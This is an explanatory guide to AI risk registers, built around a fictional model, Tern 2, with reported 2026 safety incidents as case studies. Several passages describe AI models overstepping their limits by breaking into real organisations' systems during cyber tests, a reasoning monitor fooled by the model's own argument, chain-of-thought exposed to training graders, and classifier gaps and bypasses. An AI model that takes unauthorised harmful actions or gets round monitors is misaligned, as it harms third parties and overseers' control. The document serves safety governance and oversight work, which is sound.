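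Some comparisons with other products are stricter. European transport regulators use a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Unlike a clause that takes effect when a competitor is careless, this rule ties newcomers to a good standard, which tightens as technology improves.

Under the Code of Practice, a developer doesn't have to meet the security commitment for a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether the Code allows the same comparison for safeguards against misuse. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a comparison made at release is not enough even for models that anyone can download, because users can later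 retrain a model in ways that weaken its protections.

Suppose a competitor releases a model that seems as good at biology as Tern 2 and has no filter. Tern 2's developer might want to switch off its own filter (M2), which blocks about 200,000 legitimate questions a month. It should first test the competitor's model, and consider that the competitor may add a filter next month. If it still decides to relax M2, it should record this as an exception, with the competitor's model as the reason, an expiry date, and the signature of whoever accepts the risk. It should leave the tolerance for R2 unchanged, so that the register shows the risk above the limit for as long as the exception lasts.

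## Linking mitigations to risks and checking that they work

Before relaxing its filter on requests and answers (M2), Tern 2's developer would want to know how much the filter reduces the biology risk (R2). The register doesn't contain that information yet. The link between M2 and R2 records only that somebody intended the filter to help, and the only finding linked to M2 is F1, in which the filter failed.

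### Where mitigations act

It helps to sort mitigations by where they act, because this affects which risks they can reduce and how quickly.

| Where it acts | Examples for Tern 2 | Risks it can serve |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Removing personal details (M3); leaving out hazardous biology texts; correcting skewed hiring examples | R2, R3, R4 |
| Model behaviour | Training Tern 2 to refuse scams, dangerous biology and requests for private details, and to rank similar applicants alike | R1, R2, R3, R4 |
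| Input and output filters | The general filter (M2); the new filter that blocks private phone numbers (M5) | R1, R2, R3 |
| Access | Identity checks on business customers (M1); the contract term against automatic rejection (M4) | R1, R2, R4 |
| Monitoring | Reviewing accounts that send thousands of similar messages; collecting customers' hiring statistics | R1, R2, R4 |
| Security | Protecting the weights from theft | R1, R2, R3 |

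R4 has no filter among its mitigations because a filter checks one answer at a time, and a single unfair ranking usually looks reasonable. The unfairness is visible only across hundreds of rankings, so the developer has to rely on training, contract terms and its customers' statistics.

Monitoring usually takes effect after the user has received an answer. It is still useful for R1, since closing an account after 50 scam messages prevents several thousand more. For R3, the first leaked phone number may already have done the harm, so the table doesn't count monitoring as a mitigation for that risk.

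Mitigations also differ in how quickly they can be put in place, so F5 has separate deadlines for a temporary measure and a lasting fix. Adding a filter is much quicker than changing the training data, but a filter offers no protection once someone has stolen the weights.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) groups safeguards by stage instead, with separate ones for research, internal use and release. A developer could usefully record both groupings, because a mitigation that protects every customer may not protect the staff and contractors who use a model before its release.

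### The 2024 expert survey, and evidence since

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts whether 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. The share who agreed varied by risk:

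| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Assessing risks before release | 70–86% |
| Outside audits of models before release | 62–87% |
| Input and output filtering | 51–84% |

The first three help find problems but can't stop a harmful answer by themselves, so they reduce risk only if someone fixes what they find. The wide range for filtering is another reason to note a mitigation's strength on each of its links.

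The survey records opinions from two years ago, and only six of the experts (7.9%) worked in industry. Uuk and colleagues also acknowledge assuming that the law would require the measures, companies would carry them out well, and competent regulators would oversee them. Those assumptions are reasonable for advice to lawmakers, but a company keeps a register partly to check whether it has carried out its measures well.

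In automated tests that Anthropic reported in 2025, a version of Claude filtered by classifiers refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts held out of training, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased computing use by 23.7%. These figures are more useful to a register than a survey result because they include the filters' drawbacks, but they cover only one model and one set of attempts.

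Incidents can also show whether mitigations work. In July 2026, an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain OpenAI's most capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI has since added restrictions on internet access and increased monitoring. Comparisons of companies' safety frameworks can't show whether mitigations work, because they assess commitments. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, including how the companies treat risks. OpenAI could have kept a commitment to use isolated environments and still had the incident.

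### What a mitigation entry should contain

After a tester got a private phone number out of the chat app (F5), the engineer added a filter to block such numbers. The filter's entry might look like this:

| Field | M5 |
|---|---|
| Design | Blocks any phone number in an answer unless it is on a list of public business numbers |
| Risks | R3; R1 (provisional) |
| Coverage | All conversations in the chat app; none through the API |
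| Test results | No leaks in 200 repeats of F5's question; 100 misses in 1,000 varied attempts |
| Key control indicator | Share of the varied attempts that M5 misses: now 10%, limit 5% |
| Cost | Blocks some legitimate numbers, such as those of new shops |
| Last test | 16 November 2026 |
| Proof that it is on | An automatic test every hour; last passed today |

The *design* field gives the reason the mitigation should work. M5's design also shows a limit, since a filter for phone numbers won't catch home addresses. For the most serious risks, a developer may need a longer argument that several mitigations together are enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. Ideally, this documentation would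 be a *safety case*, the kind of evidence-based argument that the aviation and nuclear industries use, but OpenAI treats that as an aspiration for now.

*Coverage* is the share of use that the mitigation applies to, along with any exemptions. Anthropic, for example, lets some users have models without certain classifiers after its staff have manually checked that the organisation is legitimate, follows company policy and keeps its information secure. The register should list a reason, an approver and an end date for each exemption. Vague descriptions of coverage are hard to check. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI now monitors "most" internal and external uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools. That may be enough for a public summary, but an internal entry should name the uses that are not monitored.

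The two results differ because the first covers only one question, while the second varies the person, the wording and the language. A reader who saw only the first result would greatly overestimate how well M5 works.

The *key control indicator*, which measures how well a mitigation works, needs a limit and a planned action if the result exceeds it. M5's result is now over its limit, so the engineer has to improve M5 or the developer has to add another mitigation. Some indicators measure time. OpenAI has a mechanism that halts a model's output in research jobs within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). If staff regularly timed practice stops, the indicator could be the stopping time, with a limit of 35 seconds.

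The number of blocked requests is a poor indicator of whether a filter works, although it's easy to collect. If M5 blocks 400 answers one week and 100 the next, perhaps fewer people asked for phone numbers, or perhaps the filter broke. Nobody gets an alert when a filter misses a harmful attempt, so testers have to measure misses with attempts they already know are harmful.

The hourly test checks that M5 is on by sending a made-up private number through the live chat app and confirming that the filter blocks it. It shows almost nothing about how well M5 works, but if someone switches the filter off by accident, the developer learns within the hour.

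### Three layers for R3

M5 misses 10% of attempts, so suppose the developer adds two more layers to the chat app. A request filter blocks questions about private people's details and misses 20% of harmful attempts. Before the app sends the answer, a second model checks the whole conversation and misses 30%.

With the two filters, the share of attempts that gets through is:

0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02, or 2%

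With all three layers, it is:

0.20 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.006, or 0.6%

Layering mitigations, often called *defence in depth*, is appealing because three mediocre mitigations can together miss only six attempts in a thousand. This figure comes from multiplying their miss rates, which is valid only if failures are independent, meaning that an attempt that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next.

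Layers that one team built from the same examples will probably miss many of the same attempts. Suppose that one attempt in ten is hard for every layer to recognise:

| | Easy attempts (90%) | Hard attempts (10%) | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request filter misses | 15% | 65% | 20% |
| M5 misses | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| Conversation check misses | 25% | 75% | 30% |
| All three miss | 0.19% | 26.8% | 2.85% |

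Nearly five times as many attempts get through, even though each layer's overall miss rate is unchanged. In the worst case, where every attempt that M5 misses also gets past the other two layers, the total would be 10%. The developer can measure the actual rate by running the same attempts through the whole product and counting how many produce a real number. It should also log each layer's decision to see which layers fail together.

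A shared fault can do similar damage even if the layers are otherwise independent. All three run in the same software, and suppose that one wrong setting disables them on 2% of traffic. Everything gets through there, and 0.6% gets through elsewhere:

0.02 + (0.98 × 0.006) ≈ 0.026, or 2.6%

About three-quarters of the leaks now come from that 2% of traffic. If the engineers spent months halving every layer's miss rate, the total would fall only to about 2.1%. Correcting the setting would bring it back to 0.6% in an afternoon, provided someone knew about it. (This assumes that harmful attempts are spread evenly over the traffic. If they were concentrated in the unprotected part, the total would be higher.)

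M3, the removal of personal details from the training data, helps here because it doesn't depend on the software that runs the other layers, and no setting in the chat app can undo it. However, M3 clearly missed at least one phone number.

### Retesting and regression tests

A *regression test* repeats a test that once exposed a problem, to check that the problem hasn't come back. The fixed set of phone-number questions based on F5 is one example. Software companies keep thousands of these tests and run them automatically after every change.

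The developer should retest Tern 2 after each new build and whenever someone changes a filter, the standing instructions or the tools the model can use. Filters change often. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* quotes a policy in which Anthropic promises to update its classifiers regularly, using what it learns from monitoring, incidents, bug bounties and red-teaming. Such updates are good practice, but testers should check each one with ordinary requests as well as harmful ones so that they also notice any over-blocking.

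Engineers shouldn't see all the test questions. If they train M5 on the exact wording from F5, it will pass that test and may still fail on a slightly different question. The testers can avoid this by giving the engineers half of the wordings and keeping the rest for the retest.

Because a language model's answers vary, a large collection of tests will also produce false alarms. If the developer keeps 200 regression tests and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, at least one will fail on 87% of runs (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). The testers should rerun a failed test with more attempts before they reopen a finding, because people will soon learn to ignore failures if too many are false alarms.

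Testing for the symptom is also better than testing for the cause that someone fixed last time. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how errors in training several Anthropic models exposed the models' written reasoning to the grading process. Monitors read this reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave. If training rewards or punishes the reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good, which would make the monitors less reliable.

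Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), quotes Anthropic's estimates that reasoning text leaked to the grader in 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and 2.7% for the later Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had believed that it had removed almost all the sources of the leak, but then it found more. A regression test for each known source would have kept passing while a new source caused the same leak. A test that checked everything the grader received for reasoning text could have caught leaks from both known and new sources.

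### Anthropic's missing classifiers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, disclosed that a mitigation had been off for eleven months on part of the company's traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the details. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with classifiers to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From then until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

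The cause was a flag, a label that software attaches to traffic to decide how to treat it. Anthropic meant this flag only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nothing from these conversations reached the people or systems that review suspicious ones. Anyone looking for a harmful conversation would have had to search the raw transcripts.

The contractors therefore had much the same exemption that Anthropic gives other users only after a manual check. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic acknowledged that many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it plans for.

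After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 examine every message that people had sent during the period and flag harmful biological content. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the transcripts | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |

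The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations were potentially dual-use. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

That conclusion is plausible, and the 62 unexplained transcripts were the obvious ones to read in full. The review of the red-teaming transcripts is weaker. Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 one of its vendors could probably have hired a malicious person, and that a red-teaming job would have been enough. Someone in that job would have had an innocent explanation for asking about weapons. The 30 transcripts checked out of 378 were clean, but up to about one in ten could still be a problem. The review also depended on Sonnet 5 to recognise harmful content.

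Because of this discovery, Anthropic retroactively raised its February 2026 rating of the risk from very low to low. Its previous Risk Report, which gave the original rating, had not considered the human-feedback platforms as a possible source of the risk. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) places this change in the category for known chemical and biological weapons, as distinct from new ones. Anthropic revised the rating because it had been wrong about a mitigation, not because the models' abilities had changed. A register should therefore recalculate a residual risk whenever the status of a linked mitigation changes.

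The gap on the platforms ended in April. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes broader fixes after separate incidents in cybersecurity tests. The company had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of AI agents and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker mitigations. Those controls address the same kind of mistake, but in employees' agents rather than contractors' conversations. Anthropic also thinks the gap implies "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

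Mowshowitz agrees that this is the right thing to worry about. If someone claimed to have bypassed the classifiers, he would think it quite likely that they had reached the model somewhere the classifiers weren't running. More red-teaming of the classifiers would probably not have revealed this gap, because it tests them only on traffic that passes through them.

### Checking that a recorded mitigation is operating

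In March 2026, a register entry that read "biological classifiers: active" would have been true of Anthropic's public products and false of its feedback platforms. Tern 2's developer can look for the same problem by comparing two counts for M2, the number of answers that Tern 2 gives by each route and the number of decisions that the filter logs:

| Route to Tern 2 | Answers in a week | M2 decisions | Coverage |
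|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | 40,000,000 | 40,000,000 | 100% |
| API | 60,000,000 | 60,000,000 | 100% |
| Contractors' rating tool | 500,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 100,500,000 | 100,000,000 | 99.5% |

A manager who saw only the total would think that M2 was running almost everywhere, so the developer should set a separate coverage limit for each route.

The list of routes should come from the servers that run the model, because people listing them from memory tend to leave out the ones they don't think of as products. The count of answers must also come from a system that the filter's settings can't affect. If one flag could remove a conversation from both counts, the counts would match and the gap would stay hidden.

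The register can then list M2 as "planned", "built" or "operating" separately for each route. "Operating" should lapse after a week unless a new count confirms it. Until M2 runs on the rating tool, the developer should score R2 for contractors as if the filter did not exist.

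## Who owns a risk, who accepts it, and when it is reopened

Now that the developer knows M2 doesn't run on the contractors' rating tool, someone has to switch it on there, and someone has to decide whether contractors can keep using the tool until then. These should be different people, because an engineer who can approve a delay to their own repair will usually find a reason to do so.

### Five jobs that are easy to confuse

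| Job | What the person does | For R3, personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Risk owner | Answers for the level of the risk and makes sure that work on it continues | Head of data |
| Mitigation owner | Keeps one mitigation working and reports when it isn't | The engineer who built M5 |
| Tester | Tries to make the model or its mitigations fail, and records the results | A member of the red team |
| Accepting executive | Decides whether the company will live with the remaining risk | Chief operating officer |
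| Auditor | Checks whether the others followed the company's rules | Internal audit |

The difference between owning a risk and owning a mitigation matters most when one mitigation addresses several risks. M2 addresses both fraud (R1) and dangerous biology (R2), which have different owners. If one owner wants a stricter filter and the other wants fewer blocked customers, the engineer who runs M2 shouldn't have to decide whose request to follow. A simple rule is that M2 must meet the stricter requirement unless the accepting executive grants an exception.

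The developer could let risk owners accept any risk within the company's limits and have them refer any risk above those limits to an executive. The head of data shouldn't be able to accept R3 when it exceeds the limits, because the data team carried out M3, the mitigation that failed.

A tester might look for leaked phone numbers, while an auditor might pick 20 closed findings and check that somebody retested each one. A company with eight employees can't fill all five jobs separately, but it can at least have someone other than the person who built a mitigation decide whether the mitigation is good enough.

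### Measure 8.1 and the three-lines model

Measure 8.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk. They can adapt the details to their own structure, but the following arrangement counts as meeting the measure:

| Responsibility | Who holds it | Nearest equivalent in a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of the whole process | A board committee or another independent body | The board's risk committee |
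| Ownership of the risks and of the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and the managers under them | The lending business |
| Support and monitoring, including risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't run research or products | The credit-risk department |
| Assurance to the board that the process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside auditors as appropriate | Internal audit |

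The bank's side of the table follows the *three-lines model*, which the Institute of Internal Auditors last revised in 2020. The lending business takes and manages risks, the credit-risk department sets limits and challenges the lenders, and internal audit checks both and reports to the board.

The executives who gain most from releasing the model own the risk because they have the power to delay a release. If a separate safety department owned it, product teams could treat it as that department's responsibility alone. But these owners have a motive to score their risks low, so the executive who monitors them must not run research or products.

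In 2013, a British parliamentary commission concluded that the three-lines model had given banks a misplaced sense of security. Responsibilities had blurred, and risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the staff who brought in revenue. Measure 8.2 addresses part of this problem by requiring boards to oversee whether people responsible for risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because a chief risk officer who has to wait behind the product team for chips may not be able to finish testing before a launch.

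The Code has lighter versions for smaller companies. For example, one board member can do the work of the oversight committee.

### Who decides at Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 8 July 2026. Under it, the chief executive and a designated employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report. They make "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any plans that follow from it. They then share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other developers' models already pose, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

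The trust can also request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. Anthropic (2026) added both powers in April. Without them, the two people who approved a report would largely decide whether an outsider examined it. The policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the public version leaves out important information.

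Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases, oversees how the company carries out the policy, interprets it, and receives reports that someone has broken it. The Code's arrangement would separate these jobs. To compensate, Anthropic lets staff send a report to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer, and a board member receives any report about the officer's own conduct. An outside party also reviews the company about once a year, but the review covers only compliance with the policy's procedures. The reviewer could confirm that two people signed a Risk Report without finding out whether they were right to sign it.

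Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decisions, including whether to accept residual risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them.

xAI's 2025 framework provided for risk owners by area, such as weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, who would be responsible for mitigating the risks in their area. That gives people outside the area somebody to ask, but it doesn't settle who may accept a risk that the owner can't reduce.

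### An acceptance record for R3

Suppose the developer tests the chat app with all three layers running, and 28 of 1,000 varied attempts still produce a private phone number. That is 2.8%, with a 95% interval of 1.9% to 4.0%, and the developer's limit is 1%. The retrained model won't be ready until February. The chief operating officer therefore has to restrict the app or accept the excess for a while. An acceptance might look like this:

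| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | R3, disclosure of personal data from training |
| Accepted level | Up to 4% of targeted attempts, against a limit of 1% |
| Scope | Tern 2 in the chat app, with all three layers on; not the API |
| Reasons | The lasting fix needs a retrained model; the app now blocks every number known to have leaked |
| Alternative rejected | Blocking all phone numbers, which would also hide those of hospitals and crisis lines |
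| Conditions | Hourly checks that each layer is on; weekly retests; a one-day limit for blocking any number that its owner reports |
| Ends early if | The measured rate passes 4%, someone suffers harm, or the app gets a new model or tool |
| Advice received | Head of data in favour; data protection officer against |
| Signed | Chief operating officer, 20 November 2026 |
| Expires | 10 February 2027 |

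Several of these fields resemble what Measure 7.2 requires in a signatory's report to the AI Office. The signatory has to give its reasons for going ahead, the conditions that would undermine those reasons, how it made the decision, and whether outside evaluators influenced it. R3 probably isn't a systemic risk under the Code, but the format works just as well for ordinary risks.

The record includes the data protection officer's objection so that later readers know somebody disagreed. If the objection turns out to be right, the company also learns to give the officer's advice more weight.

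The expiry date matters because temporary acceptances easily become permanent when nobody reviews them. The developer should decide now what will happen on 10 February if the new model is late. For example, the app could block all phone numbers except those on a short list of emergency services. If the chief operating officer wants an extension instead, the chief executive should have to sign it.

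When the chief operating officer accepts a risk, that acceptance binds only the company. The person whose number leaks hasn't agreed to the risk and keeps the same rights under the GDPR.

### Dividing ownership between the developer and its customers

R4, unequal treatment of job applicants, still has no owner. The easiest solution is to split it by what each company can change. Only the developer can retrain Tern 2, so its head of product could own the risk that the model ranks equally qualified people differently. The supermarket's head of recruitment should own the risk to its applicants, because only the supermarket can see them and switch off its hiring tool. Each company can accept only its own part. If the developer decides that a small bias in the model is tolerable, the supermarket still has to decide whether the resulting shortlists are tolerable too.

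The division also depends on what the supermarket does with the model. If it fine-tunes Tern 2 on its past hiring decisions, it takes on more of the risk, because the developer has never tested that version.

The two owners need a way to reach each other. Besides giving the supermarket advance notice of a new model, the developer could keep the old version available while the supermarket repeats its tests. In the other direction, Measure 9.1 of the Code requires signatories to tell customers and users about any direct channels for reporting serious incidents.

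The head of product should also be responsible for comparing hiring statistics across customers, because five customers might each have a gap that is too small to concern them but disadvantages the same group.

### Independence, and the dismissals at OpenAI

A check is more independent when the people doing it don't depend on the company for their income, can see what they need, and can publish what they find. Anthropic requires that an outside reviewing organisation have no financial interest in the company, and that its reviewers have no close personal relationships with anyone who works there. Reviewers can criticise Anthropic publicly as long as they leave out confidential information. But Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days of sending them a report, and doesn't yet require the review to finish before the board and the trust examine the report. A critical review could therefore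 arrive too late to affect their discussion.

Measure 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to give enough outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days.

Employees are in a harder position because the company can dismiss them. In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, according to Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

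The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it fired him because of how he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate how its agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter, he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The researchers also warned in the letter that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

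The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. An employee assigned to talk to an outside investigator could still share something the company had forbidden, and a company could use a vague confidentiality rule to remove a critic. Chan reports that OpenAI gave no more specific explanation. Whatever the reason, colleagues who don't know exactly what the three did wrong may decide it is safer to tell METR less.

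Legal and voluntary protections may not cover a case like this. Under Measure 8.3 of the Code, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that the company doesn't retaliate against people who give the authorities well-founded information about systemic risks. METR is a nonprofit, not a public authority, so this wording doesn't clearly protect an employee who shares information with it. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees who report safety risks or legal violations, and requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). But an internal channel is of limited use to an employee working with an outside investigator.

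Tern 2's developer could prevent much of this uncertainty by agreeing in writing, before an outside investigation starts, what its staff may share and who decides in unclear cases. It could also log what they share. In a dispute, both sides could then refer to the agreement and the log.

### What reopens an entry

Reopening an entry means its owner has to recheck the score and the mitigations by a set date. Any acceptance should lapse unless the executive who accepted the risk confirms it. The recheck may well end with no change.

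| Trigger | Example | What to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| New version | Tern 2.1 replaces Tern 2 | Every entry, because the old results describe another model |
| New tools | Tern 2 gets web search through the API | The entry for F3, attacks through web pages, which so far covers only the chat app |
| New users | A school buys the chat app for its pupils | R3, and perhaps a new entry on harm to children |
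| Failed mitigation | M2 turns out to be off on the rating tool | R1 and R2, for contractors |
| Incident | Police trace a large fraud to Tern 2 | R1 |
| Outside finding | A university publishes a jailbreak for biology questions | R2 |

The Code has similar triggers. Under Measure 7.6, signatories must update their report on a model if they have reasonable grounds to think their case for accepting its risks no longer holds. Examples include new capabilities or tools, changed uses, better testing methods, and serious incidents or near misses involving the model or a similar one. If a signatory is changing the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the change.

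Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if, for example, the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. The exception for unchanged models seems a little generous, since attackers can get better at bypassing a filter while the model stays the same. However, a new bypass could itself count as a trigger for an update.

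A developer has to look for triggers. Measure 3.5 suggests user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties, and watching public forums and known malware. For R1, someone at the developer might search fraud forums each month for mentions of Tern 2.

Too many triggers are also a problem. If every small update reopens every entry in full, owners will start confirming scores without reading them. The Code allows for lighter tests at chosen points, followed by a full assessment if the results warrant one. After a small update, Tern 2's developer could involve an owner only if a regression test fails, and reserve full reviews for new versions.

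### Reporting incidents

Some incidents must also be reported to a regulator. The table compares the Code with SB 53, based on the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025).

| | Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| First deadline | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | 15 days |
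| Urgent cases | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Follow-up | At least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that | An amended report, if the developer wants to file one |

The Code's deadlines run from the day the developer learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved in an incident. Developers must keep records of the incident for at least five years. In California, members of the public can also submit reports, through the portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

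SB 53 covers far fewer events. It defines a *critical safety incident* as theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during tests designed to provoke it is excluded.

This definition proved narrow in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Mission Local reported that an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. LawAI, which analyses AI law, thought it "far from clear" whether the attack triggered the reporting duties in California, New York or Illinois. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company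 had opposed the law before making this request. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting* (2026).

A developer's own triggers for reopening a risk should therefore be much more sensitive than the law's. Suppose a violent former partner uses a phone number from Tern 2 to find and injure someone. The Code would probably require a report within 15 days, but SB 53 would probably not require one, because a single injury of this kind fits none of its four categories. The developer should reopen R3 the same day, whether or not a report is required.

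### The 2026 incidents during Anthropic's tests

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three cases in which its models broke into real organisations' systems. In each test, Anthropic had asked the model to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network and had told the model it had no internet access. The test environment, built by an outside partner, was in fact connected to the internet.

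- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed it in about an hour, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into a security company's systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

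Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with the partner. Neither company had checked that the network was closed, which is the same kind of gap as the one between the developer and the supermarket. Anthropic says it is now approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. It has since asked outside testers who run unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the network settings before every evaluation and monitor each run as it happens.

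The July post treated the incidents as more an operational failure than a fault in the models' behaviour. A developer that accepted this explanation could have fixed the network, updated one entry in the risk register and closed the matter.

Five days later, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations during the institute's tests. This happened in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately turned on internet access, so an accidental connection couldn't explain the results.

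In September, Anthropic changed its diagnosis, judging that the models had explained away evidence that the systems were real and had recklessly pursued their task. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied too much on what the model wrote about its own beliefs. Even before METR's independent investigation began, preparing material for it had led Anthropic to a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

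If a company in Anthropic's position kept a register like Tern 2's, the two explanations would have changed different entries:

| Entry | After the July explanation | After the September explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Test environments give models access to real systems | Reopen, mark the isolation as failed, and name one owner for network settings | Add the fourth incident and the wider search |
| Models take harmful actions to complete a task | Probably no change | Reopen, and link all four incidents and the UK institute's finding |
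| Monitors miss dangerous behaviour | Reopen, because nobody was watching these runs closely enough | Add that one monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 attack |
| Customers use models for cyberattacks | No change, because the company believes its public safeguards would have blocked the attacks | Link the tests in which Fable 5's filters would have blocked the three main incidents |

The monitor that would have missed the Mythos 5 attack reads the model's written reasoning. That reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated, so the same faulty argument would have overcome both the model's caution and the monitor's check on it.

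In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 attack, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the models' outputs described the setting as a simulation, correctly this time. The newer models still failed often, so Anthropic should keep the entry on harmful actions open for them as well.

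The first explanation of an incident should go into the register as "suspected", as with the weakness behind F5. Someone outside the responsible team should confirm it, because the explanation determines which owner must act. If the cause is a network setting, the evaluation team can fix it in days, but a fault in the model's behaviour may need changes to training.

These incidents involve models similar to Tern 2, so its developer should also check whether its own test environments can reach the internet, and write the missing entries on loss of control and cyber offence. Both tasks are more urgent because of F3, in which Tern 2 followed instructions on a web page.

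## What published records and outside studies show

Tern 2's register is invented because companies almost never publish real ones. The nearest public equivalent is Anthropic's Risk Report, which the company expects to issue every three to six months. The second, a 186-page report published on 14 August 2026, covers events up to 15 July.

While a system card reports on the tests and safeguards of one model at release, a Risk Report assesses all of Anthropic's models together, including ones that only its staff can use, and rates how much of each risk remains after mitigations. The first report, published in February, opens with a summary table that closely resembles a risk register. For each risk, the table gives a description, the models concerned, what they can do, current mitigations, future plans and an overall rating, but it has no row for an owner.

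### How the ratings changed between February and August

| Risk | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Misalignment in high-stakes settings** (called "sabotage" in February): a model with powerful access tampers with an organisation's systems or decisions | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| **Automated research:** AI speeds up research so much that it upsets the balance of power, or helps AI systems with dangerous goals | Very low | Low |
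| **Known chemical and biological weapons:** people with few resources gain access to them | Very low but not negligible (later revised to low) | Low |
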